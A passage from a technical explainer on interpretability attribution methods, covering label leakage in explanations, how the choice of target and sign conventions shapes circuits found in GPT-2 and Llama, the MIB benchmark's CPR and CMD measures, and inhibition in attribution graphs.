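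The explanation does this by leaving out evidence against the label. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". If the explanation for "will be readmitted" omits "denies", a 55% risk of readmission could look like 80%.

Explaining the predicted class instead prevents this leakage on average, since an explanation that depends only on the input can't contain more information about the label than the input does. But an individual explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death by adding up contributions to the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. "Sepsis" contributes +2, "aged 70" contributes +0.3 and "responding to antibiotics" contributes −1.9. The total is 0.4, a risk of 60%. Showing only the two phrases with the highest scores leaves out the antibiotics and implies a risk of 91%. Showing "sepsis"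 and "responding to antibiotics" would imply 52%, which is much closer to the model's estimate.

The problem here is hiding the negative score, not choosing a target. A reader who saw all three phrases with their signs would know that the evidence was nearly balanced.

### SHAP-KL

*SHAP-KL*, which Jethani and colleagues propose as an alternative, doesn't choose a class. It values a set of features $s$ by how closely the prediction from those features, $p_s$, matches the prediction from all of them:

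$$v(s) = -D(p \,\|\, p_s)$$

A feature's score is its Shapley value, here an average of the increases in $v$ from adding the feature. Each increase equals the average gain in the log-probability of a label drawn from $p$. SHAP-KL therefore averages over the possible labels, as the derivation above does, so it can't leak the true label on average.

SHAP-KL doesn't always prevent overconfidence. In the patient example, if a hidden phrase contributes nothing to the log-odds, the SHAP-KL scores are 0.12 for "sepsis", 0.02 for "aged 70" and −0.12 for "responding to antibiotics". The two highest-scoring phrases are the same as before and still suggest a risk of 91%. The antibiotics get a negative score because, without "sepsis" to balance them, they move the prediction away from 60%. Jethani and colleagues define the best ranking as the one that keeps the divergence lowest on average as the reader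 sees more features. Here, that ranking would put the antibiotics second. They acknowledge that SHAP-KL doesn't optimise this measure directly.

They tested ten methods on three clinical tasks: detecting a heart disorder in electrocardiograms, grading eye disease in retina photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. For each method, they showed a separate model the highest-scoring 1% of the input, then 2%, and so on, and averaged the log-likelihood of the correct answer. They had trained this model on inputs with random parts missing so that it could handle incomplete data.

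When the methods explained the true label, many class-dependent methods did better with part of the input than the model did with all of it, on all three tasks. SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, each did so on only one task, and only slightly. Theory rules out leakage for these two, so their gain must come from the imperfect model. It was smaller than the gain for the class-dependent methods, so leakage probably explains most of the difference.

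The comparison is less one-sided when the class-dependent methods explain the predicted class, as they would in practice. The table pairs each KL method with its single-class counterpart. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retina photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S (predicted class) | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
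| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP (predicted class) | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |

The KL methods did better on the electrocardiograms and the photographs, although the difference between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S on the photographs was within the margin of error. The single-class methods did slightly better on the discharge summaries. Grad-CAM, which also explains a single class, did at least as well as both KL methods on the electrocardiograms, with a score of −0.069.

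Jethani and colleagues still see a use for class-dependent methods when someone wants to explain the same class for every input. For example, if a model predicts the probability that a molecule stops a bacterium from growing, a chemist wants to know what raises that probability for each molecule, and no label influences the choice of target.

### Leaks through the choice of features

An explanation can pass on hidden information even if it never uses a label. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) studied systems in which a selector looks at the whole input and decides which features to show, and a predictor sees only those features.

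Suppose the correct answer is the sum of two binary features. The selector shows only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. A predictor that has learned this code is always right, because it can answer 2 when shown the first feature, 1 when shown the second, and 0 when shown nothing. The selector used both features and encoded the sum in its choice of what to show, but a user would conclude that at most one feature is enough to find the sum.

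Oosterhuis and colleagues say a selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of any label or hidden feature. They prove that a selector leaks unless the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. This criterion is stricter than comparing the visible features with the full input. In the example with $x_1 = 0.2$, a label of 0 is only 65% likely given the visible number alone, but a reader who knows the rule can be certain of it, because the rule shows an $x_1$ below one half only when the label is 0.

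Methods can fail the stricter test even if they use no label when they make an explanation. One that fails is REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had classed with SHAP-KL as aware of the whole distribution. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten binary features and calculated how well any system without leakage could predict the answer from a given number of them. REAL-X and three other methods exceeded this limit, so they must have leaked. One of the others, TabNet, predicted perfectly with two features, although the answer depends on all ten.

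Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, selects features in steps. Each choice is final and depends only on the features already selected, so the method cannot leak. On six artificial tasks with separate test data, it predicted at least as well as the four leaking methods. They suggest that leaking makes a system more likely to overfit.

This guarantee requires the selector to make its first choice before seeing any of the input, so that choice is the same for every input. The selector also has to run again at each step. SUWR is a new classifier with its own selector, so it doesn't explain an already trained network. Even a person who reads a whole report before underlining the important sentences violates the condition. A predictor trained together with the selector can learn to decode such choices, but a doctor who reads the underlined sentences probably can't, so hidden opposing evidence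 seems the more serious problem for human readers.

### Four choices of target

The source that adds 1 to the dog logit allows a direct comparison of the four choices. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, so the network's prediction of "cat" is wrong. The scores again approximate the effect on the log-probability of the target class.

| Target | Score of the source | Needs the label? | What the score describes |
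|---|---|---|---|
| True label, "dog" | +0.8 | Yes | The source made the correct answer more likely |
| Predicted class, "cat" | −0.2 | No | The source opposed the network's decision |
| Label sampled from the prediction | −0.2 or +0.8, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | No | The sign is random; the average square is 0.16 |
| All classes, weighted by probability | 0.16 | No | How strongly the source affects the prediction, without direction |

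Using the true label or the predicted class as the target gives the same scores whenever the network is right. For a network with 95% accuracy, the choice matters for one input in twenty, but those are the inputs that someone looking for the causes of errors cares about. On those inputs, the label is needed to see that the source was pushing towards the right answer. Studies of circuits in language models also often build the correct answer into their targets. The predicted class is the better target for explaining why the network chose "cat", and it works on photographs without labels.

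Sampling a label mainly saves computation compared with using all the classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, computing a separate gradient for every logit would take 50,000 backward passes, while a sampled label takes one. But a single sample is noisy. For this source it gives a square of either 0.04 or 0.64, whereas using all the classes gives 0.16. Averaging over many inputs removes most of the noise, so a sampled label is better suited to ranking sources over a whole dataset than to explaining one photograph.

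## How does the choice change the circuits found in language models?

Researchers also use attribution scores to find circuits in language models. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually score every component and keep those with the highest scores. The circuit they find therefore depends on what the scores refer to and on whether "highest" means most positive or largest in magnitude.

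*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The paper's target, which this literature calls the *metric*, is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the metric averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The metric uses the label, but subtracting the lower logit from the higher one would give nearly the same target without it, because the correct name almost always has the higher logit.

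### Activation patching and attribution patching

*Activation patching* measures a component's effect by giving it the activation it would have had on a different input, the *counterfactual*. For the prompt about Mary and John, the counterfactual could be the same sentence with three unrelated names. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
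3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one, and record the new logit difference.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one to get the head's score, then repeat for the next head.

Suppose the original logit difference is 3.5. If overwriting a head lowers it to 2, the head's score is +1.5, which is positive because its real output favoured "Mary". If overwriting another head raises it to 4.2, that head's score is −0.7. These scores are raw signed attributions, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline.

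Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many connections to test. *Attribution patching* estimates all the scores at once from the gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual and $m$ the metric, the estimate is

$$(a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input with $a'$ as the baseline instead of zero. For example, if a head outputs $(2, 1)$ on the original and $(0, 2)$ on the counterfactual, and the gradient is $(0.5, -0.3)$, its score is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-0.3) = 1.3$. Scoring all the heads takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass. The score for a connection between two components uses the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input.

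The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes between $a'$ and $a$. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, also tests versions that average the gradient over five steps between the two inputs or activations, as integrated gradients does.

The counterfactual, like any baseline, determines what counts as a contribution. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head that promotes names in general does the same in those sentences, so replacing its output changes little and its score is near zero. They also tried replacing activations with zero, which gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation.

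### Heads that lower the correct name

To find the heads that act on the output directly, Wang and colleagues overwrote each head's output only along its direct path to the logits, so that the other heads still received the original. The logit difference dropped sharply when they did this to any of three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position within the layer. These heads attend strongly to the correct name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them *name movers*.

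Overwriting heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large increase instead. These *negative name movers* also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through each head as if it attended to nothing else, and counted how often the name was among the five highest logits. This happened over 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the heads' output, the figure was 98% for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head. The two heads lower the logits of names so reliably that their negative scores can't be noise in the attribution.

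Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a less confident prediction can have a lower average loss even if its loss is higher when the model is right. Suppose there are only two possible names, and the negative heads reduce a logit difference of 5 to 3.5. When the preferred name is correct, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.030. When it is wrong, the loss falls from 5.01 to 3.53. The negative heads therefore lower the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. A head with a negative score on nearly every prompt in a dataset of easy sentences could still lower the model's loss on ordinary text.

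McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later devoted a paper, *Copy Suppression*, to a single attention head, whose behaviour they named copy suppression.

The circuit also contains four *S-inhibition heads*, which reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". Overwriting their output increases that attention and lowers the logit difference. These heads therefore have positive scores when the target is the logit difference, but their scores would be negative if the target were the name movers' attention to "John", because the sign of a head's score depends on the target.

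Scores for single heads can also mislead about the effect of removing several at once. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together and expected the behaviour to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call *backup name movers*, had taken over their role. They suspect the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

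The final circuit has 26 heads, including the negative and backup ones. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A simpler circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, which they describe as comparable to the larger circuit's result. The test couldn't detect that two strong heads were missing because it measures only the total, and a circuit can reach the right total by leaving out similar amounts of support and opposition.

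A harder test did separate the two circuits. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both were affected equally. They call this property completeness, a different sense of the word from attributions adding up to a total. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, the larger circuit behaved much like the model, while the simpler one lost far more of its performance. But a search for the worst sets found gaps between circuit and model of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit, so even the larger circuit's 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

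### Three rules for choosing components

The choice of score can change the circuit even when each component's effect is undisputed. Suppose four components and a bias determine the logits of three possible next words, "Mary", "John" and "the". The bias gives "the" a logit of 3, and the components contribute only to the logits of the two names.

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | Signed score, Mary minus John | KL divergence if removed |
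|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +4 | 0 | +4 | 1.58 |
| Negative head | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.15 |
| Head that promotes all names | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Weak helper | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.02 |

The full model has logits of 5.5, 3 and 3, so the logit difference is 2.5 and "Mary" has a probability of 86%. If a circuit can have only two components, each rule picks a different pair. Here, removing a component sets its contributions to zero.

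| Rule | Components kept | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed score | Name mover, weak helper | 4.5 | 81% |
| Highest absolute score | Name mover, negative head | 2 | 26% |
| Highest KL divergence | Name mover, head that promotes all names | 4 | 96% |

Ranking by signed score drops the negative head and produces a circuit that prefers "Mary" to "John" almost twice as strongly as the model does. Ranking by absolute score keeps the negative head and produces the circuit whose logit difference is closest to the model's. But this circuit's most likely next word is "the", because it lacks the head that makes the model predict a name, which doesn't affect the logit difference. That head does affect the KL divergence, which compares all three probabilities. However, the KL scores of the name mover and the negative head, 1.58 and 0.15, don't show that the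 two heads work in opposite directions.

With Wang and colleagues' counterfactual, the head that promotes all names would keep its usual output, so leaving it out of the circuit would do no harm. How much the rules differ can therefore depend on the baseline.

### Two measures in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers were using one word, faithfulness, for two goals. Some wanted circuits that perform a task well, and others wanted circuits that behave like the full model, including parts that hurt performance. Their benchmark measures the two separately. Both measures start from the fraction of the model's behaviour that a circuit $C$ recovers:

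$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activation replaced by its counterfactual activation. A circuit has $f = 1$ if it matches the full model and $f > 1$ if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model.

To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark computes $f$ for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two measures are

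$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favors the correct answer, so higher is better and there is no upper limit. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) measures how much the circuit's behavior differs from the full model's, so zero is best.

Mueller and colleagues added connections in order of signed score for CPR and absolute score for CMD, starting with the highest. The results below are for the indirect-object task on two small models.

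| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mask trained with KL divergence | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
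| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The effect of signs is clearest for activation patching on GPT-2 small. When Mueller and colleagues ranked the connections by signed score, the circuits recovered 230% of the model's logit difference, averaged over all sizes (a CPR of 2.30). When they ranked the same kind of scores by absolute value, the average distance from 100% was 2 percentage points. The signed circuits' CPR is excellent if the goal is to find the parts that favour the correct name, but the circuits are badly wrong as a description of what GPT-2 small does, because they leave out parts that oppose that name.

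Signed ranking can also fail to find circuits with a high CPR, even though that is its purpose. With signed ranking, attribution patching had a CPR of 0.26 on Qwen, no better than random scores. Its circuits ranked by absolute value had a CMD of 0.15, which implies that they recovered at least 85% of the logit difference on average and would have had a far higher CPR. One possible reason is that some of the gradient's signs were wrong. A connection with a large score of the wrong sign goes to the bottom of a signed ranking but stays near the top of an absolute one. Averaging the gradient over several steps largely fixed the problem.

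The method in the benchmark closest to selection by KL divergence learns a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 for each connection. Training keeps the KL divergence from the full model low while using few connections. The numbers have no sign, so both rankings give the same circuits, which imitate the model closely without exceeding it. On a multiple-choice task with Qwen, however, the mask's CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using KL scores instead of signed ones, because the mask method also evaluates many connections together, while attribution methods score each one separately. The mask method also needed too much memory for the larger models.

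Information flow routes are target-agnostic because they score connections with the same clipped formula as ALTI and don't use the logit difference. On Llama-3.1 8B, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.83 on the indirect-object task, worse than the 0.74 for random scores, although they beat random scores in most other cases. The missing target may not be the only cause, because the method also ignores the counterfactual and builds circuits by a different search. In a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, information flow routes and attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs both scored 0.71 for identifying the right connections, where 1 is perfect.

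Activation patching measures each effect exactly, but it did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow, and that the effect of removing one connection doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many. The backup name movers illustrate the second problem. Across all tasks and models, attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on both measures.

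Large circuits contribute most of the weight in both integrals, since circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range of $k$. Random scores get a CPR of about 0.25 because $f$ rises to 1 in the last step, from half the connections to all of them, which adds a quarter even if smaller circuits recover nothing. For finding a circuit small enough to read, $f$ at the smallest sizes is more useful than either integral, and signs can matter a great deal there.

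*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a related weakness of CMD, which is meant to favour methods that find negative components but can give them worse scores for doing so. Suppose four components contribute +3, −2.9, +2 and +1.5, for a total of 3.6. The two largest in absolute value add up to 0.1, so a circuit made of them recovers 3% of the behaviour. The two most positive add up to 5, or 139%, which is closer to the full model. A method that overlooked the negative component would therefore get a better score for a two-component circuit.

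*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry to a competition based on the benchmark, gave priority to positive connections even when the aim was a low CMD, because this brought $f$ closer to 1, especially in small circuits. For CPR, it repeatedly resampled the data to find connections whose scores were consistently positive. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour. But a low CMD alone is weak evidence that a small circuit contains the model's negative components.

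### Inhibition in attribution graphs

Circuits like these cover a whole dataset of similar prompts. An *attribution graph* instead traces the steps of a model's computation on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the model's fully connected layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separately trained network that imitates them using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt, so that each feature affects later ones linearly. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from it to target $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the connection between them has the value

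$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The connections into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinearity, so every feature in the graph serves as a target. The features' activations are never negative, so a negative connection always means that the source lowers the target. The graph includes only active features, which need a positive input, so normalising by the target's sign would change nothing.

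Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the logits, and then, among those nodes, the connections responsible for roughly 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

Signed attributions make it hard to define what percentage of a feature's total each connection contributes. If two connections contribute 5 and −4, their shares of the total are 500% and −400%. Taking absolute values first gives shares of 56% and 44%. Strong inhibitory connections then survive pruning, but a reader can no longer tell from the shares that the two contributions nearly cancel. Setting negative values to zero gives the first connection 100% and removes the second. A reader of a pruned graph therefore needs to know which convention was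 used for pruning, as well as the signs of the remaining connections.

Attribution graphs leave out some inhibition even before pruning. When one feature suppresses another completely, the suppressed feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model by Anthropic, features for familiar people and facts switch off features that represent being unable to answer. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by pairing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works for someone who already suspects what is missing. Searching tens of millions of inactive features without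 a hypothesis is much harder, and they suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Many of these weights are by-products of compression. Keeping only the weights between features that are often active together is an obvious way to filter them out, but it also removes important inhibitory weights, because if one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two are never active together. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score can still find such weights, as it did for the line-break feature.

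Holding attention fixed also hides inhibition that works by changing attention. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so a graph of the Mary and John prompt would show the copying of "Mary" but omit the heads that steered attention away from "John".

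### Neurons with negative activations

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons instead, which brings back the problem of negative targets. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron can be strongly active and negative, because its activation is the product of a SiLU and a second quantity that can have either sign. For example, if the SiLU outputs 1.8 and the second quantity is −1.5, the activation is −2.7.

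The attribution method RelP resembles LRP. It treats the SiLU as multiplication by a fixed number, as LXT does, and holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. This leaves one nonlinear step, the product inside each neuron. Gradient times input counts a product twice. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6, so the score is 18, twice the output of 9. RelP halves the gradient at each product, which restores completeness without averaging over many steps.

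To score a connection, RelP first computes the source's contribution to the target neuron, $A_{s \to t}$. Arora and colleagues then divide this by the target's activation $v_t$ and multiply by the target's own score for the output, $R_t$:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{A_{s \to t}}{v_t}\, R_t$$

This is the quotient from LRP, and they note that it corrects for the sign of $v_t$. Suppose sources P and Q contribute to a neuron in three situations.

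| Neuron's activation | Neuron's score for the output | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q | Flow from P | Flow from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | +3 | −1 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| −2 | +3 | −3 | +1 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −3 | +3 | −1 | −4.5 | +1.5 |

In the second row, the neuron supports the output by being negative. The flow correctly gives P a positive sign because P makes the neuron negative, even though its raw contribution of −3 looks like inhibition. In the third row, the neuron opposes the output, so Q gets a positive flow for counteracting the neuron. The sign of a flow therefore describes the source's effect on the output. To find out whether a source facilitates the neuron itself, one has to divide its contribution by $v_t$ without any further step.

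Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement, such as whether "The parents" is followed by "are" or "is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's logit difference almost perfectly, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of it. A circuit made of the about 100,000 connections with the largest absolute scores among the top 1,000 neurons recovered over 80% of the behaviour.

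They also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and call it the best attribution method there, but the margin is small. Its CMD averaged 0.08 over five tasks on Llama 3.1, the same as plain attribution patching and slightly better than the 0.10 for integrated gradients over inputs. They report only CMD, so the comparison doesn't show how well RelP's signed ranking works.

In a case study on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the same team used the sum of the model's five highest logits as the metric. They kept a neuron only if its score was at least 0.5% of that sum. This rule excludes every neuron with a negative score, however large its magnitude, so the resulting graph can't contain a counterpart to the negative name movers. The metric also shares a weakness with single logits, since adding 1 to every logit raises it by 5 without changing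 the prediction.

For the question about Dallas, the rule kept 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. A sum that includes both words can't measure a neuron's effect on the choice between "Austin" and "Texas", because a neuron that adds 2 to "Austin" and subtracts 2 from "Texas" would get a score of zero and drop out of the graph.
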